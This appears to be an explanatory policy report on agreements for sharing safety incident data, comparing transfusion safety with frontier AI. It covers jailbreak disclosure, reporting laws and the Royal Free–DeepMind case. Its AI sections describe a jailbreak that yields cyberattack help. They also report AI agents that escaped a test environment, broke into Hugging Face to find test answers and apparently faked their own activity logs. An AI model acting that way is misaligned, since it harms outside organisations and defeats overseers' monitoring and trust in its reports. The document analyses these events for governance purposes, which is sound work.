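# Standing and Case-by-Case Agreements for Sharing Safety Incident Data Between Organisations

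## What is shared after a safety incident, and two ways to authorise it

In safety incident data sharing, an organisation that has found out why something went wrong gives the details to others that could suffer the same failure. In the UK, SHOT (Serious Hazards of Transfusion) collects reports of transfusion reactions and errors from every healthcare organisation involved in transfusing blood, and recommends changes in return. A body like this, which receives data from several organisations and passes on analysis or alerts, is called a hub. Computer security has had one since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began taking in reports of software flaws and arranging fixes among the affected vendors. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) presents this history as a model for AI. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most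 capable general-purpose AI models, began sharing such data only recently.

Someone with the authority to release incident details must agree before an organisation shares them. Under a standing agreement, the parties sign one contract and can then share any material within its scope without further approval. If they use per-request approval, each release needs its own application and decision. A framework agreement combines the two methods by having the parties sign general terms once, then approve each use or dataset separately under those terms.

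### A hospital and an AI developer

Ashby Hospital and the developer Corran are inventions, though real events resemble both.

At Ashby, a nurse gives a patient a unit of red cells labelled with his name but matched by the laboratory to somebody else. He has a mild reaction and recovers. The laboratory traces the error to its label-printing software, which prints the next two labels in the wrong order after a print job is cancelled. Dozens of other hospitals run the same software.

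Errors of this kind are fairly common. In *Laboratory Errors*, a chapter of SHOT's annual report, Tuckley, Swarbrick and colleagues (2026) counted 92 component-labelling errors in UK transfusion laboratories in 2025. Staff caught 43 of them in time. Swapped labels were a recurring problem, and information technology contributed to 341 of the year's 535 laboratory errors, excluding near misses. Someone would have to compare the details of the 92 errors to find out how many had a common cause, because the totals don't show this.

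The other laboratories need only three things from Ashby, but they need them today: the name and version of the software, what triggers the fault, and advice to check every label by hand until the supplier fixes it. The supplier needs the printer logs. SHOT needs an account with enough clinical detail to classify the event. A research team that wanted to know whether the fault had already harmed patients elsewhere would need patient records from many hospitals. Ashby's managers fear that a claimant's lawyer will use their own investigation against them, and that the patient's details will get out.

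Corran's red team, the staff whose job is to attack the company's own model, finds a way of wording requests that gets past the model's safeguards (a jailbreak) and obtains real help with cyberattacks. The method doesn't depend on anything peculiar to Corran's model, so it probably works on rivals' models too. The rivals' safeguard teams need the method itself to test their own defences. Government officials need to know how serious the jailbreak is. Customers who have built products on the model mostly need to know whether to change anything.

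Corran has a recent reason to hesitate. In June 2026, within days of Anthropic releasing Claude Fable 5, US officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off public access entirely. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the ban the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model. Anthropic and the government then spent two weeks examining the finding. The Decoder reported that many less capable models could spot the same software flaws, and that every model tested reproduced the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic's model had been taken off the market over a weakness common to much of the industry.

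The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, says companies hold back because they fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage and legal liability. The fear of liability is much the same as Ashby's. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a developer may avoid documenting its model's risks because the record could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. The competitive fear seems easier to overcome. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, those three rivals already exchange information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models, a threat they all face.

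### From an alert to the raw records

"Incident data" covers material of very different sensitivity, and the right form of permission depends on which of it the holder means to send.

| Material | At Ashby | At Corran | What it can give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Software version, trigger, stopgap check | Safeguard affected, severity grade, whether a fix exists | Little beyond the fact of a failure |
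| Counts and scores | Labelling errors per month | Share of attempts that got through, model by model | Unflattering comparisons; small numbers may point to a person |
| Incident narrative | Who did what, in order, and how the patient fared | How the red team found the method and what the model produced | The identity of patient or staff; the outline of an attack |
| Investigation file | Staff interviews, printer logs, analysis of causes | Why the safeguards failed, design of the fix | Admissions of fault; trade secrets |
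| Working method | Steps that make the software swap labels | The prompts themselves | For Corran, a ready means of attack |
| Raw records | Patient-level records | Full transcripts of model evaluations | Health details of many people; dangerous model output |

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret. The law protects it as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves, and its transcripts record every prompt and answer.

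An alert about a jailbreak can give a severity grade instead of describing the method. Anthropic has published a draft scale from 0 to 4 for cyber jailbreaks. The grade rises with how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it serves, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to obtain. A rival that receives a "level 3" alert knows to act quickly but learns nothing about the method. Grades can become outdated. In Anthropic's own illustration, a jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have counted as serious in December 2021 but counts for nothing now because every scanner detects the flaw. The Frontier Model Forum is taking comments on a comparable scale until 21 December 2026 and, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, advises against relying on it before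 then. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade the jailbreaks in their own models, often against rubrics that outsiders cannot see, and have a strong incentive to grade them too low.

It can be hard to judge whether a narrative identifies someone. In one of the case histories that Tuckley and colleagues published, an older patient was waiting for a hip replacement at an isolated hospital that sends its blood samples out by aeroplane. The flight did not go, nobody in the laboratory told the ward, and the hospital cancelled the operation. The account contains no name or date, but it has to mention the aeroplane because the lesson is about what to do when the flight does not go. A colleague or neighbour might still recognise the patient, and whether data protection law applies depends on that possibility. In *Data sharing covered by the code*, the UK regulator, the Information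 Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a travel company that removes names and addresses from records of individual journeys. Those records remain personal data, since someone could very likely identify the travellers by combining the records with other information, such as social media accounts. Figures for how many people travel on a Friday are anonymous, so the data-sharing rules do not apply to them.

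Working methods and raw records are the riskiest material to share, but sometimes only they can settle a dispute. During the Fable 5 affair, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. It then obtained a report that it believed to be the basis of the order, and concluded that other companies' models could do the same things. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the report, calling the official response "way out of line" with its contents. Her view is somewhat weaker evidence because Anthropic chose her to read the report, but later tests supported it. Developers do share such material when they have a channel for it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* lists repositories of jailbreaks among the things its members have shared.

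### The three forms at work

Suppose Ashby, SHOT and thirty other hospitals had signed a standing agreement two years before the error. They would have agreed its scope (laboratory incidents, without patients' names), its permitted uses (the purposes for which recipients may use the data), and who at each hospital may send and receive data. On the day, Ashby's transfusion manager checks that the alert falls within the scope, removes anything that does not, and sends it without review by a lawyer or committee. The other laboratories test their printers that afternoon. When Ashby finds a faulty refrigerator the following spring, the manager follows the same steps under the same agreement.

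In British transfusion safety, SHOT and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) have a standing agreement to share data. The final draft of MHRA and SHOT's *Data Sharing Agreement* (2018) runs for five years, then renews a year at a time unless one side gives notice. SHOT may use the data only to improve patient safety. Either organisation needs case-by-case approval to share the material with an outsider. The organisation that supplied it must consent in writing, and the request must make clear what the outsider will do with it.

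Now take Ashby's agreement away. A hospital in another region has heard about the error and wants the investigation file.

1. It applies in writing, stating which documents it wants, what for, and how it will protect them.
2. Ashby's data protection officer checks that the law allows the release and considers whether a shorter document would do.
3. A senior manager approves, narrows or refuses the request and records the reasons.
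4. The two hospitals sign terms for this file.
5. Ashby sends it. If the other hospital wants the file on the refrigerator, it applies again.

The ICO's *Data Sharing Code of Practice* (2021) includes template forms for the request and the decision. The procedure suits an investigation file, which contains interviews and admissions. It is a poor way to warn people, partly because it is slow and partly because somebody has to apply, and the laboratories that most need the warning do not know there is anything to apply for. Ashby could begin the process itself, but it would then have to make a separate decision for every hospital on its list.

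A research team that wants patient records from many hospitals is a natural candidate for a framework agreement. NHS England, which leads the health service in England and controls access to national patient data, uses one. The team's university signs a single Data Sharing Framework Contract, which covers the whole institution. For each request, the university and NHS England then sign a separate Data Sharing Agreement. According to NHS England, this agreement describes the specific data, the purpose, the security measures, the legal basis and the service through which the team will get access. The university may start a request before the framework contract is in place, but it cannot obtain the agreement until the contract is in place, and no data are shared without an agreement. A second study needs a new agreement under the same general terms.

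An agreement's title does not reliably show whether it is standing or case-by-case. A "Data Sharing Agreement" at NHS England authorises one request, while the agreement of the same name between MHRA and SHOT covers years of data sharing.

"One-off" causes similar confusion, because people apply it both to a contract signed once and to data shared once. A standing agreement is signed once but supports any number of releases, whereas a one-time permission covers only one. The ICO uses the term for exceptional decisions to share data for an ad hoc, unexpected or urgent purpose, and contrasts these with routine sharing, in which the same organisations regularly exchange the same datasets. This distinction is based on frequency and planning, and has little to do with who approves the sharing. Ashby's alert is unexpected but can go out under a standing agreement, while a monthly extract to the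 research team is routine but rests on the approval of one request. The lack of any agreement does not rule out a warning in an emergency either, since the ICO advises organisations to assess the risk and do what is necessary and proportionate.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Ashby and Corran may also have to notify an authority, whatever they choose to tell their peers. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief distinguishes three activities that people often treat as one.

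| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an event, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Among many parties | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containing the damage and repairing it |
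| At Ashby | Alert to other laboratories | Notice to the regulator | Treating the patient, taking the software out of use |
| At Corran | Method to rivals' safeguard teams | Notice to a government body | Blocking the jailbreak |

Standing agreements, per-request approvals and frameworks all apply mainly to information sharing. Incident reports are usually required by a law or an order, so the holder doesn't need to negotiate permission to submit one. The Forum warns designers against mixing information sharing with incident reporting. It argues that if taking part in a sharing scheme can itself trigger a duty to report, companies will sensibly share less.

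It also argues that near misses and early warning signs belong in voluntary channels, since broad reporting duties would make serious cases harder to spot. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so its preference for narrow duties is unsurprising. Others share its interest in near misses. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes an August 2026 plan, from an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations, for confidential reporting of AI security incidents and near misses.

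Transfusion figures give some reason for caution about relying on goodwill, because reporting that depends on staff finding time can decline just as safety worsens. Near-miss reports from UK laboratories fell from 268 in 2024 to 157 in 2025. Tuckley and colleagues doubt that laboratories became safer, because cases of serious harm rose over the same year. They suggest that staff may have detected fewer errors or had less capacity to take part. In 149 of the 535 error reports, staff said they had too few people for the workload.

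The three activities can share paperwork. Under their joint arrangement, MHRA and SHOT both work from reports in MHRA's online system, which MHRA uses for regulation and SHOT uses for learning. CNAS has proposed that two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, run a standing process to take in each new jailbreak finding, reproduce it and test it on models from across the industry. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give a similar job to an independent clearing house, which would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time.

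## Separating reports the law requires from sharing by choice

Before Corran decides what to tell its rivals about the jailbreak, its lawyers have to work out what it must tell a government. A sharing agreement cannot change what the law requires, and telling a sharing group does not count as making a required report. Hospitals such as Ashby must also file reports, but the rules for AI are newer and do not cover many of the events that other developers would want to hear about.

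### What frontier developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) set the pattern for American states. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does), or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
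- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A risk counts as "catastrophic" only if a model is foreseeably likely to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident such as an autonomous cyberattack.

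Corran's jailbreak fits none of the four, because nobody has been hurt and the model did not deceive its developer. The law therefore does not require Corran to report it to California.

When an incident qualifies, the report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Every frontier developer must report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to do so, up to $1 million.

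The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same four triggers and requires the same short report, but the deadline is much tighter, at 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that all three states define a critical safety incident identically.

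In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns "undue delay" into deadlines for companies that sign the code. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that signatories must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Their reports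 must cover the chain of events and the root cause, which is far more than California or New York requires.

The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that this has yet to be proved in practice. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of global turnover for breaking the rules, according to The Next Web.

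The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is still a bill in the US House of Representatives. As introduced in July, it would make theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, reportable even if nobody was hurt. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and that its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. By 1 December, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her version would widen incident reporting and override only less strict state laws. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January, it will have to be reintroduced.

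| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | From 1 January 2027 | In force | Bill |
| Is harm necessary? | Yes, except for deception | Yes, except for deception | Usually; a serious cybersecurity breach is enough | No, for weight theft, loss of control or deception |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
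| First report due | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days | 72 hours |
| If there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to law enforcement |
| Secrecy | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Officials must keep it confidential | Confidential; need-to-know access |
| Authority may pass it to | State bodies and the federal government | Other government bodies | Other regulators | State attorneys general who opt in |

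### What other developers hear

Every recipient in the last row of the table is part of a government. California's and New York's laws do not expressly forbid officials from warning another developer, but an official whose law lists only government recipients will probably not send Corran's report to Corran's competitors. Article 78 of the AI Act is similar. Arnold and Llerena note that it permits exchanges with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements, which could give American officials, but not American companies, access to European reports.

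Developers may learn something from annual summaries. California's first is due from January 2027 and will contain anonymised, aggregated information. New York's start a year later and may also include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. This is the broadest provision for sharing information in either state's law, but a developer with the same flaw could wait many months for the summary, and the office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity. The authorities may also have little to pass on. A rival's safeguard team could learn from a report with a date and a plain statement that something had happened, but not how to test for it.

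Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to alert vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public. Meanwhile, the developer can alert them itself. The exemptions from public records law cover the report in the state's files but do not stop Corran from giving the same facts to anyone it chooses.

Exemptions from public records laws may not protect everything a developer volunteers. California's exemption is for reports of critical safety incidents, so a company's account of a near miss could be open to a public records request. That is a reason to ask about confidentiality before sending the account to the state.

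### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Without being told to, AI agents built on those models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people publish AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

Fortune (2026), using dates from Hugging Face, reports that the attack ran from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, and on 16 July announced that an autonomous AI agent had been responsible, without saying whose. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its investigators connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI then notified Hugging Face and publicly disclosed its part on 21 July. The Financial Express quoted a European official as saying that OpenAI had informed the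 Commission before the news became public. A week later, in an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it was also contacting the owners of other online services whose accounts the agents had used.

Tom's Hardware put the delay in telling Hugging Face at ten days. OpenAI was unaware of the attack for most of that time and seems to have acted within about a day of making the connection. In late May, an internal team had already seen agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp the extent of the agents' activity. A sharing agreement would not have helped Hugging Face during those weeks, because the people who could have warned it did not know a warning was needed.

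An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a required report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena had been less certain. No one was injured and the financial damage was limited, so deception was the only one of the four reporting triggers that could still apply. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, and that the test was arguably not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. They found a material increase in catastrophic risk the hardest to establish.

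The evidence of deception has since become stronger. On 26 August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research published an independent investigation. Mission Local reports that it found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which the public did not know when the official spoke. The official's view may also not settle the matter, because only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and he has announced an investigation into the attack.

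New York's law was not yet in force, and the same doubt about deception would have applied under it. If the attack had qualified, the 72-hour period would have started on 20 July at the latest, and a lawyer could have argued for an earlier date because of what the internal team saw in May.

According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the EU counts cyberattacks as serious incidents, but the duty to report begins only once a model is on the market. The model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The exemption looks weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that played a smaller part in the attack. OpenAI did file an EU report about a separate case, in which its agents took over a German wiki and outside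 researchers noticed. The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. The bill does not define loss of control, but agents that leave their test environment and attack another company are a fairly clear example.

So the public learned of the attack because two companies chose to talk about it. Relying on voluntary disclosure also limited what the public learned. Mission Local reports that the outside investigators could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to look into how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

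### What companies have promised each other

Governments and companies signed two sets of commitments in the autumn of 2026, neither of them legally binding. In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google and Meta, both represented in the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign, nor did the United States or China.

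The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, has produced firmer deadlines, but for how each company runs itself. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. A company could meet these deadlines without alerting a competitor to an incident, so companies that want a dependable promise of alerts still need to write one into a contract with each other.

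### Whether sharing should set off a report

The Forum's fear that reporting duties will deter sharing has some basis in the state laws, though taking part in a group could trigger a report only indirectly. A developer has to report incidents involving its own models, so Corran doesn't have to report to New York when it hears that a rival's model has caused harm. But if the rival describes the signs of deception it missed, and Corran's engineers then find the same signs in their own logs, Corran may have grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and 72 hours to report it. It would have had no deadline if it had stayed out of the group, so a cautious lawyer might advise it not to listen to such accounts.

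In Europe that advice would be risky. The Future of Life Institute notes that signatories of the Code must track incidents through outside sources, including media reports, research papers and incident databases. A company would therefore find it hard to justify ignoring incident data from its own sharing group.

Exempting anything a company learns from its peers would remove the deterrent to sharing, but it would also let companies avoid reporting bad news by sharing it with the group first. A better, narrower rule would say that sending or receiving material never counts as an incident or as an admission of one, but that how a company learned a fact does not affect whether it must report it. Competition law would still give companies a reason not to share, though a bill before Congress would ease that restriction.

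The Frontier Model Forum also objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause, because they lead to hasty, unreliable reports. California and New York have largely avoided this by requiring only a short statement at first and letting developers amend it.

The reply to the Forum is that confidential sharing must not replace public accountability. Arnold and Llerena observe that many of the best questions about the Hugging Face attack came from outsiders, including academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI's competitors, who could ask them only because the facts were public. They add that when disclosure is voluntary, the companies that disclose the most attract the most criticism.

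The attack also shows that a private channel can leave out the organisation that most needs an alert. The Forum has piloted sharing among Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An alert confined to those six companies would not have reached Hugging Face, the victim. Required reports are only a partial remedy because the state laws also keep them out of public view, but they do give the facts to someone who does not work for the industry.

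### Clauses that keep required reports moving

If a confidentiality clause doesn't allow for reports the law requires, a company may have to break either its contract or the law. The following terms avoid this.

1. Required reports take priority. A workable wording is: "Nothing in this agreement prevents or delays a report that a party reasonably believes the law requires, and no party needs another's consent to make one." The words "reasonably believes" matter because a company with 24 hours to act cannot first settle an argument about whether the incident qualifies.
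2. The permitted uses include legal reporting. The Forum has published nine uses that its members may make of shared information, such as improving safeguards and planning incident response, and reporting to an authority is not among them. The full agreement may well allow it, but a new agreement should do so expressly.
3. The supplier of the material gets notice but no veto. A party that needs another's information for a report includes only what the report requires, marks any trade secrets, and tells the supplier when it files, if the law allows. It does not wait for a reply.
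4. Each party keeps to its own deadlines. An embargo, a joint investigation or a disagreement over severity does not postpone them. The party files what it knows and amends the report later. Each party also names someone who can authorise a report at any hour, since OpenAI's alert on 19 July came on a Sunday.
5. The hub does not stand in for the authority. Sending material to the hub does not satisfy a duty to report, and the hub files nothing on a member's behalf unless that member has appointed it in writing and the law permits it.
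6. Staff remain free to speak to officials. SB 53 bars frontier developers from entering into any contract that stops employees responsible for critical safety risks from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. A confidentiality clause that binds those employees needs an exception for this.
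7. Parties may warn whoever their own models have harmed or put at risk, including organisations outside the group. They can do this without revealing another member's confidential material. OpenAI needed no one's permission to contact Hugging Face in July, and joining a sharing group should not have meant that it did.

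## What patient records require before they can be shared

Before Ashby can share the records of the patient who received the mislabelled blood with a neighbouring hospital, it needs permission from the patient or from a law that allows disclosure for a particular purpose. The two hospitals cannot waive his privacy by agreement, because it exists to protect him and he has not agreed to their terms. Their contract can require the receiving hospital to guard the records and use them only for stated purposes.

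The alert to other laboratories can be shared without permission because it contains no information about patients. Sharing the incident narrative requires permission, which is harder to obtain for the raw records.

### American routes under HIPAA

An American hospital with Ashby's fault would have to follow the privacy rule under HIPAA, a 1996 federal law. The rule allows a hospital to disclose identifiable records for certain purposes without the patient's authorisation.

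Treatment is the least restrictive route for sharing a patient's record. A hospital may send the record to anyone who is treating the patient, without a contract. If the man who had the transfusion reaction moves to another hospital, its doctors can receive his full record, but hospitals that have never treated him cannot get it this way.

"Health care operations" means the work of running and improving a hospital, including patient safety work. One hospital may send records to help another improve its quality, but only if both have or had a relationship with the patient and the records concern that relationship. This suits hospitals that regularly transfer patients to each other, but it would not let Ashby send a named patient's file to thirty laboratories across the country.

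For public health purposes, a hospital may report to authorities with a legal mandate to collect information about disease and injury. It may also report problems with a product regulated by the Food and Drug Administration to the product's manufacturer, which could include a supplier of blood-bank software. Other hospitals do not qualify to receive these reports.

The fourth route requires a contract. A "limited data set" leaves out names, street addresses, phone numbers and record numbers, but can keep dates, towns and five-digit zip codes. A hospital may release one for research, public health or health care operations once the recipient has signed a data use agreement. Guidance for researchers from UW-Madison, the University of Wisconsin's main campus, lists what the agreement must do:

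- state the permitted uses and who may receive the data
- forbid any other use or disclosure, unless the law requires it
- require safeguards, and a report to the hospital of any use outside the terms
- hold the recipient's agents to the same restrictions
- forbid the recipient to identify or contact the patients.

Two American hospitals could use such a document as a standing agreement to share transfusion data, as long as every release stayed within the limited data set and the stated uses.

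Organisations could also take the data outside HIPAA by de-identifying it. The usual method, Safe Harbor, is to remove 18 kinds of identifier. The alternative is to pay an expert to determine that the risk of identification is very small. Safe Harbor is easy to apply but loses a lot of detail, since it removes every place smaller than a state and every date more exact than a year. Someone investigating a printing fault would want to know whether the errors began in the week of a software update, which they could work out from a limited data set but not from a Safe Harbor file.

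Even after completing the checklist, the hospital must have no reason to believe that the remaining information could identify someone. The account of the hip operation and the missing aeroplane might not meet this requirement.

Researchers who need names or record numbers must get each patient's authorisation or a waiver of it. UW-Madison adds that a hospital releasing records under a waiver must log the disclosures.

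### British routes

A British hospital has to satisfy two bodies of law before sharing patient records. One is data protection law, which requires a lawful basis for using personal data and a further condition for health data, and limits the data used to what the purpose needs. Hospitals do not usually rely on consent under data protection law, because it separately allows them to use data to provide care and carry out their public functions.

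The common-law duty of confidentiality, which comes from court decisions, protects what a patient tells a clinician in confidence. The National Data Guardian (2018), who advises the English health service on patient information, argued in a letter to the ICO that the test is what the patient would reasonably expect. By custom, a hospital can assume consent when it shares information for the patient's direct care or for local clinical audit. The nurse, the laboratory and the doctors at Ashby can therefore discuss the transfusion freely. The patient would probably not expect laboratories elsewhere to read a narrative with his name in it. Because only one patient is involved, Ashby could ask him for consent.

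A research team that wants thousands of records cannot practicably ask every patient for consent. *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) describes the alternative under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006, which is to apply through the Confidentiality Advisory Group at the Health Research Authority for approval to use confidential information without consent. The approval covers the activity described in the application, and data protection law still applies.

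| Route | Continuing sharing, or a decision per use? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US: treatment | Continuing | Recipient must be treating the patient |
| US: health care operations | Continuing | Both hospitals need a relationship with the patient |
| US: public health | Continuing | Only certain authorities and manufacturers |
| US: limited data set | Continuing, under one data use agreement | No names, contact details or record numbers |
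| US: authorisation or waiver | Usually a decision per study | Covers only the research described |
| UK: data protection law | Continuing, while the purpose and data stay the same | Sharing must be necessary and proportionate |
| UK: implied consent | Continuing | Direct care or local clinical audit |
| UK: section 251 | A decision per activity, which may then run for years | Consent must be impracticable |

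The form of agreement tends to depend on the route by which records are shared. The Open Data Institute's *Step 2*, a guide to choosing data agreements, describes a group of family doctors' practices around Penistone, in northern England, that share records for patients' care under one standing agreement. In Denmark, a research institution signs an ongoing agreement with the health data authority but applies separately for each research use, much as universities do with NHS England. The Danish records, with direct identifiers replaced by codes, stay on the authority's platform.

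### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In September 2015, the Royal Free London, one of the largest NHS trusts, signed an agreement with Google that turned out to have no sound legal basis. Google's AI company, DeepMind, was developing Streams, a phone app to alert clinicians when a blood test suggested acute kidney injury. In November, the trust began sending identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. Powles and Hodson report that the data included every blood test from the previous five years, admissions and discharges, and details far removed from kidney disease, such as the setting of broken bones. Nobody told the patients, and the public learned the scale of the transfer in April 2016 from an investigation by *New Scientist*.

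The trust maintained that it had shared the records for clinical safety testing, relying on implied consent for direct care. Taylor and Wilson (2020) acknowledge this in *Reasonable Expectations of Privacy and Disclosure of Health Data*, correcting their earlier account. That argument could cover patients whom clinicians were monitoring for kidney injury, but by the trust's figure the condition affects a little more than one in six inpatients, and the data also covered people who had left hospital years before. The National Data Guardian also objected that clinicians could not yet rely on an app still in testing, so the transfer was not for direct care even if the finished app would be.

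In July 2017, the ICO ruled that the trust had broken data protection law, breaching at least four of the eight principles then in force, according to HSF Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017). Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law* reports that the regulator reasoned that someone who had been to the emergency department in the past five years would not expect a third party to have their records for testing an app. The trust had also failed to show that it needed to send 1.6 million records.

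The agreement ran to eight pages and had several gaps:

- **Purpose.** DeepMind said publicly that it was building a kidney app. The contract also allowed it to build decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems".
- **Amount of data.** The ICO found that the terms did not do enough to keep the data to the minimum or to confine its use to a limited purpose.
- **Links to other data.** DeepMind promised that it would never connect the records to Google accounts or products, but Powles and Hodson found no such term in the contract.
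- **Control.** They also found no adequate written requirement that DeepMind act only on the trust's instructions, and argued that it was making enough decisions to share legal responsibility for the data.
- **Timing.** The trust and DeepMind began their privacy assessment only after signing, and it ignored the historical records.

Suleyman and King (2017) gave DeepMind's side in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*. They wrote that the ICO had accepted that the trust stayed in control and that DeepMind followed its instructions. Powles and Hodson had reached a different conclusion. Suleyman and King conceded that the 2015 agreement should have been much more detailed. The parties had replaced it in November 2016 with a far fuller contract, which DeepMind published along with its later NHS contracts. DeepMind had also appointed nine independent reviewers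 of its health work.

The ICO did not fine the trust. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* doubts that the failings could have met the legal test for a fine, which required that substantial damage or distress be likely. Instead, the trust promised to establish a proper legal basis, assess the effects on privacy and commission an independent audit. The ICO's *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019) reported that the trust had done all this and that the ICO had no outstanding data protection concerns. The ICO also accepted the trust's evidence that clinical testing had required large volumes of data. The size of the transfer may therefore have been defensible, but the trust had sent the records before justifying its size.

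Confidentiality was harder to settle. The trust's auditors, the law firm Linklaters, had argued that a disclosure is acceptable if it would not trouble a reasonable clinician's conscience. The National Data Guardian rejected this test because it considered the clinician's point of view the wrong one to judge from. The ICO called the test inconsistent with accepted thinking, but admitted that hospitals needed clearer guidance.

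In December 2024, the Court of Appeal dismissed a claim for damages against Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million patients whose records were transferred. Morrison Foerster's *All Class, No Action* explains that the claim failed because not every patient had a realistic prospect of proving a reasonable expectation of privacy in their records. The decision makes mass claims of this kind difficult, but the court did not endorse the transfer.

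A standing agreement is convenient because it is broad, but breadth was largely the problem at the Royal Free. If Ashby wants a standing agreement for patient data, it should be able to name the legal route for sharing each kind of data the agreement covers, and exclude any kind that has none.

### A privileged channel for American hospitals

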